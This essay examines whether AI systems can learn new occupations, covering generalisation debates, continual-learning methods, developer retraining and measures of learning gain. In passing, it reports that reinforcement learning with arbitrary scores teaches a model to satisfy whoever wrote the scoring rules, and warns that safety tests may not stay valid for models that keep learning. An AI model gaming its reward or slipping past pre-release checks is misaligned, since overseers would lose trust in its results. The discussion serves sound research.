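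Chollet wants to measure intelligence, so he has good reason to count prior knowledge against a system. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficiency in acquiring skills, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. But if the question is whether people will still be needed, prior knowledge is as good as learning. A system that could already do every future job would leave people with no work to do, even though it would score very poorly on Chollet's measure.

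Nobody can give a system all the knowledge that future jobs will require. Pfister and Jud (2025), in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*, argue that ready-made skills can replace intelligence only where all conditions are known in advance. The world is only partly predictable, so a system that has to deal with it must be able to create new skills.

Chollet also distinguished several levels of generalisation:

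| Level | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty | A program that plays tic-tac-toe by going through every possibility |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | Telling cats from dogs in new pictures |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a family of related tasks | Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | People |

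Broad generalisation would probably be enough for an electrician who starts installing solar panels, but designing aeroplanes in 1905 required something closer to extreme generalisation. When Chollet wrote, he thought even the most advanced AI systems had arguably not reached broad generalisation. They have surely reached it in some areas since, given results such as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3.

He added that a system may seem to generalise only because its developers prepared it for the situation. He therefore wanted tests that neither the system nor its developers had seen. A future occupation would meet this condition better than almost any benchmark, because nobody can prepare for it.

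### Byrnes and Ngo

Steven Byrnes doubted that language models would generalise far enough. In the thread under *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he pointed out that the physicist Edward Witten, using intuitions built up over many years, could answer many questions about string theory in one second that were far beyond the AI of 2023. A chess grandmaster with one second to think could also easily beat GPT-4. Byrnes suggested that the person in Ngo's comparison should start out knowing only things written several times on the internet.

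Byrnes also preferred a different measure, adapted from Cal Newport's book *Deep Work*. Newport judges how demanding a task is by asking how many months it would take to train a bright recent graduate with no background in the field to do it. For language models, Byrnes replaced the graduate with someone who had read the entire internet. The resulting measure of learning time excludes whatever one can learn by reading.

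Ngo objected that graduates need no training to finish a long video game, summarise a whole book or spend a month planning an event, though AI systems could not do these things at the time. AI can summarise books now, but the objection still has some force, because a task may be hard for a machine even if people need no training for it.

As an example of what he did not expect such systems to do, Byrnes imagined giving a very strange machine, unlike anything on the internet, to someone good at tinkering. Over weeks or months, this person takes it apart, tightens and loosens things, swaps parts and watches what happens. By the end they understand it well enough to answer questions and suggest improvements after a second's thought, far better than an AI could. His work on the lidar was a real case of this.

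He made the same prediction about programming. He thought AI coding assistants built on language models, "current and future", could not handle a program that even someone who had read the whole internet would have to puzzle over for a few weeks.

Ngo answered that nearly all human knowledge is on the internet, so one would have to cherry-pick questions to find a gap. He added that GPT-4 had presumably also inferred many intuitions that nobody had written down. Byrnes replied that one could ask Witten to think of a question that no AI could answer, and then to answer it himself. He did not consider this cherry-picking, because choosing what to explore is an important human ability, and people who want to make money or do science can choose where to look for an advantage.

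But Ngo pointed out that an AI could also set questions that no person could answer in one second, such as a hard calculation or a link between two distant subjects. Byrnes thought the time limit made that comparison unfair, because a person might answer such a question with more time, whereas if GPT-4 could not answer Witten's question in five minutes, it probably could not in a thousand years. Ngo replied that this difference in time limits was the whole point of his scale.

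Ngo had also called it unfair to test an AI on questions from one expert's project, such as the lidar. Whether or not the test is fair, such questions make up a large part of a new occupation. Its first practitioners work on problems that hardly anyone else has studied, and employers pay them for knowing the answers. An AI system would have to learn those answers too, through months of exploration or by some faster route.

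Byrnes also argued that two tasks that take a person the same time can differ enormously in difficulty for AI. He expected AI to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book soon, a task that might take a person a month. But he thought a month of new lidar research was "forever beyond LLMs" (large language models) without new algorithmic breakthroughs. Ngo agreed that AI would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected a smaller gap between them. He thought a really good summary of such a long book would also require exploring many connected concepts.

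### From short tasks to long ones

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued in the same thread that skill at short tasks would carry over to long ones. He expected that once AI systems were really good at everything that takes a person 2,000 seconds (about half an hour), they would quickly generalise to much longer tasks with a bit more scaling and tuning. Developers could train them mostly on short tasks and add a little fine-tuning on longer ones.

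Kokotajlo contrasted this with the views of Ajeya Cotra, Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, three other researchers who think about AI timelines. He believed they expected an AI to need a great deal of training on long tasks before it could do them. As a rough guess, they would put the computation needed to train an AGI with 2020 methods at 10³⁶ operations, against his own 10²⁹. This ten-million-fold difference depended in large part on how well skills carry over from short tasks to long ones.

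If the argument also holds for learning, a system that can learn well for a day might need only a few examples of longer learning to keep learning well for a year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, similarly thinks that people who had only done varied and difficult eight-hour school projects could probably complete a year-long one, though they would struggle at first. Another participant in that discussion, who had taught philosophy, disagreed. He said that his students, who had written only short essays, found serious, lengthy papers hard, and that good researchers have usually done a few projects of similar length before. But if a few long projects are enough, developers could presumably supply them, as long as AI systems learned as much from each one as people do.

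*What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence*, a forum post, gives a reason to expect less generalisation. Psychologists distinguish *fluid intelligence*, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from *crystallised intelligence*, accumulated knowledge and skills. The post suggests that language models have much more crystallised than fluid intelligence. Longer tasks come with less training data and depend more on fluid intelligence, so results on short tasks would overstate how well models can do long ones.

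Its author gave only about a 20% chance that this would seriously slow AI progress compared with some of the faster forecasts, and mentioned evidence against it. For example, models had become much better at chess, although the number of games in their basic training data had probably not changed much since 2023. They also do better when they reason for longer, which would be odd if they were only applying simple rules of thumb.

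The results since 2023 favour Kokotajlo. METR now has trouble finding tasks long enough to measure the best systems. But developers have also had three years to collect better data and train on longer tasks, so the results do not show how much of the progress came from skills learned on short tasks carrying over to longer ones. Completing a long task also does not show that a system learned anything it could use in the next one.

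### Mollick's keyboard

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, ran a trial that resembles Byrnes's example of the strange machine. He had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and, as he describes in his newsletter One Useful Thing, asked it to turn a tiny USB keyboard, the Codex Micro, into a game console. He could find no public instructions for doing this. Fable studied the code of the keyboard's two apps to find out how to change the colours of the keys and detect movements of the knob and joystick. It then wrote six games, including one in which the player cracks a safe by turning the knob. It did this from a single prompt, without help, and the games worked on the first try.

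The keyboard was also fairly new. OpenAI had opened orders for it in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches a keypad for AI agents* (2026), so the model may have seen little about it in training. But New Atlas' *OpenAI launches Codex Micro hardware for AI coding* and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's first hardware device is an RGB macropod* both report that it is based on the Creator Micro 2, which its manufacturer, Work Louder, already sold. The older device has the same 13 switches, dial, joystick and touch sensor.

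This is good evidence of generalisation, because Fable had to make an unfamiliar device do something it was not designed for. It isn't much of a test of Byrnes's prediction, because his tinkerer spends weeks or months on the machine, while Fable presumably spent only hours on the keyboard. A skilled programmer who had read the whole internet would probably not have needed weeks either.

Fable could also find out how the keyboard worked by reading the apps' code, which contained everything it needed in a form that language models handle very well. Nobody has written such a description of Byrnes's machine, so the only way to learn about it is to try things and see what happens.

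Mistakes may also do more harm on a physical device. Pfister and Jud point out that trying huge numbers of solutions works for some puzzles but fails when only a few attempts are possible. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink. Someone who sends a keyboard the wrong colour can send another, but an engineer who sets a laser too high may ruin the detector. A simulation would help only if someone already understood the device well enough to simulate it.

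Being physical is not essential to Byrnes's argument, since he also mentioned new fields of mathematics. The new code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is therefore stronger evidence against him than the keyboard. (He has not given up his doubts, and argued in 2026 that training a system to imitate people does not produce one that keeps learning.)

Another of Mollick's trials is closer to Ngo's chief executive example. He told Fable to launch a business that would make him at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople which parks and water projects are getting money, often before the work goes out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced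 the plan in a semester. But he stopped before finding out whether Fable could run the business, so the trial covered the planning but not the months of decisions that would have followed.

Mollick also had Fable build a course website based on a class that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was like a children's game. Fable could fix such problems in minutes, but only after he pointed them out. In a new occupation, there might be nobody experienced enough to do that.

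### Adapting quickly and learning for years

Greenblatt divides fluid intelligence into two parts, which helps to explain why these trials leave so many questions unanswered. *Short-term* fluid intelligence is the ability to adapt to a new situation as it comes up. *Long-term* fluid intelligence is closer to how much a learner gains from limited experience over a longer period. He thinks AI systems are relatively stronger at the short-term kind than the long-term kind.

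The keyboard trial and ARC-AGI-3 both test mainly short-term adaptation. Becoming a surgeon also requires long-term adaptation. If Greenblatt is right, an AI system might start a new occupation well ahead of people and fall behind them later. Suppose workers begin with a skill of 20 out of 100 and gain 8 points a year, while a machine begins at 60 and does not improve. The machine is better for the first five years, and the workers are better after that. To do without learning, a system would have to generalise well enough to match those workers in their tenth year.

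The developer could keep the machine from falling behind by releasing a better version within those five years. Greenblatt also expects the weakness to be temporary. He thinks AI will overtake people in fluid intelligence too, within about four years of becoming able to do all AI research.

Most jobs may need little fluid intelligence of either kind. Another participant in these debates argued that most workers perform routine mental operations, and that many of those who reason afresh would do as well with an enormous memory of past cases. If so, a system with broad knowledge could do most jobs, including many new ones. A new occupation starts with no past cases, but they accumulate as people do the work.

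Even when people can gain a skill only through practice, a machine may be able to use another method instead. *Unbraided (&Can you intuit 4d space better than Astra?)* (williawa, 2026) describes a puzzle game meant to give players a feel for four-dimensional space, which may take people many hours of play to develop. A computer can calculate the positions directly, so it might solve the same puzzles without any such intuition.

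### When generalisation would be enough

Generalisation can replace long learning if a new occupation mostly recombines skills the system already has, or if the system can quickly pick up whatever is missing. As a rough formula, suppose a person with no background needs *N* hours to learn an occupation. The machine already has a share *s* of what it requires, learns the rest *v* times as fast as a person, and has to wait *w* hours for results that no learner can speed up. The time it needs is then

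T = (1 − s) × N / v + w

Wind turbine technicians mostly combine existing skills. They need to know about electrics, mechanics and working safely at heights, all of which people had written about before there were wind farms. If the training takes a person 4,000 hours, and a machine already has 95% of the knowledge and learns ten times as fast, it needs about 20 hours. (It would also need a body that could climb the tower.)

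The first prompt engineers could quickly learn what they didn't know. A beginner could try an instruction on a chatbot and see the result within seconds, so *w* was close to zero. An AI system that could run its own experiments might have become competent in a day.

Surgeons already knew how to operate on hearts when Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in 1967, but his patient lived for only 18 days. Doctors still had to learn how to keep the body from rejecting the new heart without leaving the patient open to infection. They also had to follow patients for five years to learn how they fared over that time.

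A machine would have had to wait just as long, so the wait alone would not have kept people ahead. But there were few patients at first, which favoured whoever could learn the most from each one and still use that knowledge years later. Nobody could have derived it from the medical literature of 1967, however well they generalised. An AI system doing the same work would have had to keep learning after its training ended.

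## How could an AI system acquire an occupation after its training, and does retraining count?

The update rule in *Continual Learning Exam* allows an AI system that keeps learning after its training to store what it learns in its weights and in the notes and skills that its harness keeps. Each can affect how the other changes, since a better-trained model may write better notes, and a developer can train the model on the notes.

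### Long context and notes

The simplest method leaves the model's weights unchanged and relies on its context and stored notes. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

An agent that relied only on its context to learn a job would soon run out of room. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, could read about 2 million tokens at once, or roughly 25 novels. An agent that got through 50,000 tokens an hour would fill that in a 40-hour week. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* puts the growth of context lengths at 30 times a year, but adds that very long contexts could be too slow or expensive unless hardware and algorithms improve a lot. An agent that stays in a job for months therefore has to choose what to keep.

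*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington et al., 2026) tested agents on chains of tasks in a test version of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a particular email. One agent, running on the mid-sized model Qwen-32B, completed 46.5% of the three-step chains when it kept a playbook of lessons from earlier attempts, and 32.4% without the playbook. It rarely completed ten-step chains either way.

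Written lessons can also get lost. In another of their tests, a program repeatedly rewrote a smaller model's instructions to suit the subject it was working on. The model's score on financial questions rose by almost 40%, then fell nearly all the way back once the program began rewriting the instructions for biology. Notes can also come up too often. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that is generally hopeful about notes, describes how the model Kimi K2.5 always mentioned a stored note about apples, while Claude ignored it when it was irrelevant.

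### Fine-tuning on recorded work

A developer can record people, or a stronger AI system, doing a job and train the model on the records. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to take each recorded step in the situation where that step occurred. Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, mention that Meta has begun to capture its employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screenshots for this purpose.

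In the Gmail experiment, Harrington and colleagues trained the small model Qwen-8B on a stronger agent's successful attempts. Before this training, the model never completed a chain of three or more steps. Afterwards it completed 40% of the three-step chains, 20% of the five-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step chains. But it learned by copying an agent that could already do the work, and when an occupation is new, there is at first no one who can already do it and whose work could be recorded.

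New training can also ruin a model's performance on its old job. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting* and have known about it since 1989. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, *a* and *b*, both equal to 5. For the old job it outputs *a* + *b*, and the right answer is 10. For the new job it outputs *a*, and the right answer is 1. If the developer trains it only on the new job, *a* falls to 1 and *b* stays at 5, so its answer for the old job becomes 6. The network could have done both jobs with *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, but nothing in the new training raised *b* to 9.

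Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, which would raise *b* to 9 in the tiny network. They can also freeze the original weights and train a small number of extra ones, as in *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation). Transformer compares these extra weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for small changes but would not turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. He has a stake in being right, because he co-founded a company that is trying to build agents that learn continuously.

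### Reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces

Reinforcement learning can train a model without an expert to copy. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Start-ups now build virtual workplaces for this training, with an email inbox, a Slack account, coding tools and a web browser.

In a widely used version called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and training compares each one with the rest of the group:

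advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1, while the others score 0, the average is 0.25. The successes have an advantage of about 1.7 and the failures about −0.6. If all eight fail, the scores are all the same, so the model has nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would succeed at least once in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. Developers can start with easier tasks or give partial credit, but the model must already be able to do some of the work before this kind of training can improve it.

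Harrington and colleagues used GRPO to teach a model facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. In one of three rounds, the model's score on the changed facts rose by 6.2 points out of 100, the largest gain of any method that changed the weights. They also used GRPO to train a model to predict from a company's annual report whether the company's share price would rise over the next 30 days. The model's accuracy fell, because share prices move for many reasons and the training often rewarded bad reasoning that happened to give the right answer.

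The same thing could happen in a new occupation. If nobody yet agrees on what good work is, the scores will be partly arbitrary, and the model will learn to satisfy whoever wrote the scoring rules.

### Changing the weights during use

The methods described so far either leave the weights fixed or change them in a separate round of training. Researchers have also built systems that change their own weights while they are in use, which is closer to what happens in a person's brain. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, describes this as turning deployment into "an adaptive process".

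*Self-adapting models* write their own training material. In the best-known method, SEAL, a model reads a passage, writes restatements and implications of it, and trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that improves its later answers.

In *test-time training*, the system uses an input to make a small update to its weights before it answers. For example, it might train on predicting the next word of a long document, so that some of the document's content ends up in the weights. One version samples the model's answers to questions that have no answer key and bases the reward only on those answers. As with voting among copies, this could make the model more confident in a mistake it often makes. Many versions also discard the update after each input, so the system doesn't build up learning from one input to the next.

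*Nested learning*, from Google, updates different layers of a network at different rates. For example, one layer might update after every 10 inputs and another after every 1,000. The fast layer can learn something new straight away while the slow one preserves older knowledge.

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) added a rest period to this design. During "sleep", the system activates some unused weights in a slower layer and trains them to reproduce what the faster layers have learned. It then "dreams" by generating practice material about the new knowledge and training on it. They compared the method with others on two tests. In one, a model had to answer questions about passages it could no longer see. In the other, a very small model had to solve abstract puzzles from a few examples.

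| Method | Correct answers, one passage | Correct answers, 200 passages | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight change | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4% | 32.0% | Not reported |
| Test-time training | Not reported | Not reported | 10% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% | 72.5% |
| Sleep, best version | 48.9% | 46.2% | 80% |

Most of the improvement in the passage test came from dreaming, since accuracy on one passage was only 35.7% without it. Training on a passage alone did almost nothing, so a system apparently has to rework what it reads to remember it, as students do. The puzzle results are less impressive than they look, because the test used only eight puzzles and the researchers had left out those that were unsolvable under standard settings.

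A more relevant experiment used two languages missing from the models' training data, Manchu and Kalamang. A model that learned both in turn just by reading about them lost most of what it had gained. With three stages of sleep, a model kept nearly all of it, while a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning severely forgot at least one language. A language with little written material is a reasonable stand-in for a new occupation, although here someone had already gathered the material for the model.

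Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that nested learning was not a breakthrough and probably only made a model "forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare the data and decide which parts of the network to update. The early nested-learning models had at most 1.3 billion weights, whereas Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an estimated trillion. When an investor asked Ali Behrouz whether his results might be enough for continual learning, he said they might be but he doubted it. The later sleep method reduces forgetting further, but it uses up spare weights each time, so a system that learned for decades would presumably need a very large reserve of them.

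Even if all of this works, developers would still have a reason to keep the weights fixed, because users could teach a constantly changing model bad habits, on purpose or by accident. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has also warned that safety tests from before release might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning.

### Can a model learn how to keep learning?

If notes were good enough, developers could avoid these problems by leaving the weights alone. In March 2026, Steven Byrnes argued that notes are not good enough. He used "real continual learning" to mean something like the way a person changes over 20 years in a new career, and he thought no system of notes could produce that change in a 15-year-old.

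Byrnes's main example was a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error, starting from random moves and changing its weights as it plays. Suppose a developer trains a *transformer*, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the program's moves over its first million steps, and then freezes the transformer's weights. The transformer may play as well as the program did at any stage it saw. But to keep improving as the program would over the next ten million moves, it would have to reproduce the effects of a long series of weight changes using only the temporary calculations it makes while reading. Byrnes thought this was practically impossible. Finding out what a learning method produces after millions of steps requires running that method, in which case the learning comes from the method rather than from imitation.

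He thought the same was true of imitating people. A language model might imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he is after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But it could not imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to years of building a new field.

Some researchers have trained models on records of other programs learning and reported that the models learned how to learn. Byrnes was unconvinced and compared this to watching a friend take an hour to find a video-game boss's weak point. He could then beat that boss in five minutes without having learned how to find weak points himself.

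Byrnes also proposed an experiment in which a developer would train a model on text with no linear algebra in it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicted that the model would fail at hard questions that the books did not answer directly. Linear algebra concepts build on one another, so a beginner can't understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication. A transformer processes text through a fixed series of layers, and the later layers can't send anything back to the earlier ones. For each new token, the model has to start again from the first layer and make sense of the textbook with unchanged weights.

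Readers answered that the model can get around this by writing. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens carries out up to a million steps in sequence, because each token goes back in at the first layer. It could work out what a matrix is, write a simple explanation and then build on that. Byrnes replied that the explanation would only be another page of the textbook, just as hard for the model to understand. One of his critics answered that models might learn to write explanations tailored to themselves, and that this might be messy and inefficient, but so was the human development of linear algebra.

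Another reply was that developers no longer train models only by imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, and as tasks get longer, a model that learns something useful early in a task will do better later in it. Training might therefore produce the ability to learn from context. Byrnes rejected this too, arguing that a frozen network cannot contain a large-scale learning method, no matter how it is trained.

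*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most purposes, without any theoretical breakthrough. If notes were not enough, a system could work from them for a few months and then fine-tune its weights on the best results. Byrnes accepted that a system that kept training on its own output would be a genuine continual learner, because its weights would change. But he doubted that a group of language models could develop useful new concepts and get them into their own weights without human help.

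Nobody had run the linear algebra experiment when Byrnes proposed it. He thought other evidence supported his view, including what he saw as agreement among mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture has since weakened that part of his case, though his main concern was whether new concepts can keep building on each other for years.

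Even if Byrnes is right, his argument matters most for occupations that develop around a new science, and it applies only to systems whose weights never change.

### Which kinds of change need new weights?

Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods on the same small model, Qwen3-8B. They found that changing the prompt was not enough in most of their tests, but no way of changing the weights worked best in all of them.

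*Self-distillation* trains a model on new material while keeping its answers close to those it gave before. It did best when the model had to learn tool use, financial questions and biology in turn, and it was the only method that left the model at least as good at all three as when it started. Compressing the context into a small add-on or making temporary weight updates caused less forgetting than rewriting the prompt, but did not produce steady learning either.

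Staying close to earlier answers became a disadvantage when some facts changed, because the model had to drop the outdated answers and keep the rest. Harrington and colleagues call the failure to do this "catastrophic memorizing".

| Method | Facts that changed on Wikipedia | Share prices after annual reports |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt or playbook | Learned the most changed facts, but damaged others | Did badly on later years |
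| Self-distillation | Struggled with new facts and damaged old ones | Improved to about 62% on later years |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Learned some new facts and kept the old ones | Got worse |
| Compressed context | Changed little | Stayed at about 55–58% |

The 62% figure is less reliable than it seems, because few later years were left to test by that point. All the results also come from one small model that did not reason before answering. A stronger model might use notes much better, and the playbook did help the larger model in the Gmail test.

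Still, a real occupation would involve all of these kinds of change. A tax adviser has to learn new software, replace last year's rates without forgetting the other rules, and gradually get a sense of which claims attract an audit. If a different method suits each one, the system also needs a way to tell which kind of change it is dealing with.

### Retraining by the developer

None of this may matter if the developer can train a new model. The first practitioners of a new occupation write reports, argue on forums and leave records of their work, and the developer can add these to the next version's training data. The shortage of data that the 2023 commenter described would then be temporary.

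How long it lasted would depend on the size of the occupation. Suppose the developer needs *N* recorded cases, and *W* people each record *c* of them a year. The developer starts a new training run every *R* years, and training and testing take *q* years. On average, the delay before the machine can do the work is

d = N / (c × W) + R/2 + q

If the developer needs 50,000 cases and a thousand people each record 100 a year, collecting them takes six months. If a new training run starts every four months, the average wait for one is two months. Training and testing take another three, which brings the total to 11 months. At past rates of new work, that delay would put only about 1% of employment beyond the system's reach. But if the occupation had only 20 people, collecting the cases would take 25 years. A method that needed only 500 cases would cut that to three months, so learning efficiency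 still matters a great deal in small occupations.

The formula also depends on people handing over their records, and on those records containing what a learner needs. A video of someone working, for example, rarely shows why they decided against something.

*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that a developer that collects successful coding sessions and trains a new model on them every month is not doing continual learning, even though this might produce very powerful coding agents. The definition in *Continual Learning Exam* is broader. It counts any update from interaction and feedback that improves later work and preserves useful abilities, and sets no minimum speed.

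In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that AI companies were paying for simulated environments to teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that if models would soon learn on the job by themselves, this training was pointless, and if they would not, AGI was not close. He pointed out that people don't have to rehearse every piece of software they might use.

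Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher called this a standard problem and said it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist has a hundred other small tasks that change from day to day. It would not be worthwhile to build a training programme for each of them, and human workers are valuable because they can do these tasks without one.

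Patel considered the objection that teaching a common skill once, in training, is more efficient than having every copy learn it at work. He accepted this for browsers and other common tools, but thought people underestimated how much of most jobs is specific to one company. He also considered whether narrowly trained AI systems could do the research needed to make machines learn. He found it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people had worked on for most of a century.

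The first half of the dilemma is weaker than the second. Employers hire accountants who already know accounting, even though they could hire a bright school-leaver and wait. Similarly, a company with a model that could learn on the job might still train it in advance, because customers want it to be useful on the first day. Advance training is therefore consistent with the company expecting the model to learn badly on the job, but doesn't show that it does.

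Whether retraining counts depends on what AGI means. Patel gave the example definition of a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. A system that could not learn on the job would probably fall short of that.

A reader of Patel's essay suggested treating all the copies of an AI as one learner. The collective could notice that it lacked a skill, build a training environment for it and update the model. Even if the collective needed far more data than a person does, its many copies could gather that data. The reader made an exception for skills like winning a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand different wars. Patel expected something similar in the longer run, with agents bringing what they learned back to a shared model.

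Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, had answered an earlier post of Patel's in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025). Lambert thinks current systems already count as AGI, and that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the direction AI is taking. In his view, developers only need to keep scaling up their systems to get something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". If the results would be indistinguishable, then whether a machine learns by updating its weights or by using a very long context makes no difference to the question about occupations. But Lambert is predicting how well such systems will work, and Patel's point was that they did not yet work well enough.

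Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was also optimistic. In August 2025 he said there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports that some observers then wondered whether Anthropic knew something that other researchers did not. Patel had been more cautious, predicting that in 2026 some company would release a product and call it continual learning, but that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years.

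### Which jobs can developers train for?

Patel's argument depends on how much work developers can turn into training exercises. Tomei and Klein Teeselink tried to estimate this for 894 American occupations, using 17,951 descriptions of tasks from a government database. A language model first decided whether each task needed a physical body. If so, the task scored zero, as 43.9% of them did. The model then rated the others from 1 to 10 on eight points, including whether anyone can check the result, whether a computer can cheaply simulate the setting and how soon feedback arrives. If S̄ is the average of the eight ratings, the task's score is

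100 × (S̄ − 1) / 9

An average rating of 1 gives a score of 0, and an average of 10 gives 100. An occupation's score is the average for its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

Data entry workers scored highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks, while 47 occupations, including dishwashers and stonemasons, scored zero. Scores by seniority were highest at the middle levels and lowest among executives. When two other language models repeated the ratings, their occupation scores correlated with the originals at about 0.97.

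Some jobs score quite differently on older measures of how much AI can help. Power plant operators and railway conductors score low on those measures because they do not work much with text. But they watch instruments, choose from a limited set of actions and soon see the results, which makes their work suitable for reinforcement learning. Chief executives and musicians score higher on the older measures because a language model can help with much of their work, but that work is less suitable for reinforcement learning because the results are hard to grade and the setting is hard to simulate. This agrees with Ngo's doubts about training an AI chief executive directly.

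The index rates how easily a developer could build the training exercises, not how well a model would do after completing them. Its ratings come from language models, which may share misconceptions about a job.

It cannot rate an occupation that is not yet in the database, but its eight points suggest how a new one would score. At first, there would be few agreed standards for checking the work, and nobody would understand the setting well enough to build a good simulation of it. Checking the work and simulating the setting would both get easier as people wrote rules, manuals and software for the job. So an occupation that scored low in its first year might score much higher in its tenth. Developers could then train a model to do it, but mostly because people had already worked out how to do the job.

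Some occupations, such as nanosystems engineers, who design things at the molecular scale, score low on the index but high on general exposure to AI. A developer that waited for such work to become easy to grade would be relying on people to do the hardest part of the learning.

### The model, the harness or the developer

Whether retraining counts depends on whether the test covers the model alone, the model with its harness, or the whole developer. If it covers the whole developer, including its data, computers and staff, the system can change its weights, and every new version is part of its learning.

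Eric Drexler's account of AI services makes the broadest choice seem natural. In a 2019 report, he described a growing collection of AI systems that each do a limited job, including some that develop new systems. When a new kind of work appeared, the development services would collect data on it, train a system and test the result. The collection as a whole would have the general ability, though no single service would have to be good at everything or learn while it worked.

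If AI did all the development, it would be hard to deny that such a collection could learn new occupations. It would meet the 2023 commenter's standard even if every service in it were a frozen model. People still do some of the development. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, "leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated closely with people on more than 90% of the work. None of the work was fully autonomous, which would have required AI to identify a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy the solution.

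The 26% covers all kinds of research and development at Anthropic, which based the figure on internal records of its own work, so it does not mean that Claude could retrain itself for a quarter of new occupations. The missing part may also be the hardest. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic's employees progress from fixing a broken export button, to finding out why a network slows down, to deciding what their team should build next. Noticing a new occupation and deciding that a model should learn it is work of the last kind.

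*Continual Learning Exam* ranks learners in five tiers by how much of their own learning they direct. In the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what the system learns from and how. In the second, the system makes those decisions within a familiar kind of work, and in the third, it can adapt to an unfamiliar field without anyone designing a new procedure. In the fourth, it does research on problems that people supply, and in the fifth, on problems it chooses. According to the CLE Team, current agents have the abilities of the lowest tier and some of the second. Learning a new occupation without human help would require at least the third.

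Until AI can do all of this, counting the whole developer as the system means counting its human staff. A company could then pass the test because its engineers had worked out how to train a model for the new job. That might be enough for a customer, who only wants the work done. But at least one occupation, teaching machines new occupations, would still depend on people's ability to learn.

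## Do current AI systems get better at a job with practice?

The best-known tests of AI at work measure how well a system does a job, but not whether it gets better with practice. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

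That is a large improvement in about a year, but it came from new models. The index counts successful projects, so it does not show whether an agent that had done forty of them would do the next one any better than a fresh copy. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November test with the same limitation. Six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met its standard for employees. A new employee who fell short in the first week might meet that standard after three months. To find out whether a model would too, someone would have to test it again after three months on the job.

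### Learning gain

*Learning gain* is a system's performance with earlier experience minus the performance of the same system without it. Suppose two AI agents handle insurance claims for a month. Each agent then gets a new batch of claims, and a fresh copy of that agent gets the same batch. The agent's learning gain is its performance on the batch minus the copy's.

| Agent | Score after a month | Score of a fresh copy | Learning gain |
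|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 70 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Agent A does the job better, but agent B improves more with practice. The comparison with a fresh copy is needed because scores can rise for reasons other than practice. If B had scored 25 on its first batch and 50 on its last, its score would have risen by 25 points, but 5 of those would have come from the last batch being easier.

Agent A also had less room to improve. To allow for this, researchers can divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

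(score with experience − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

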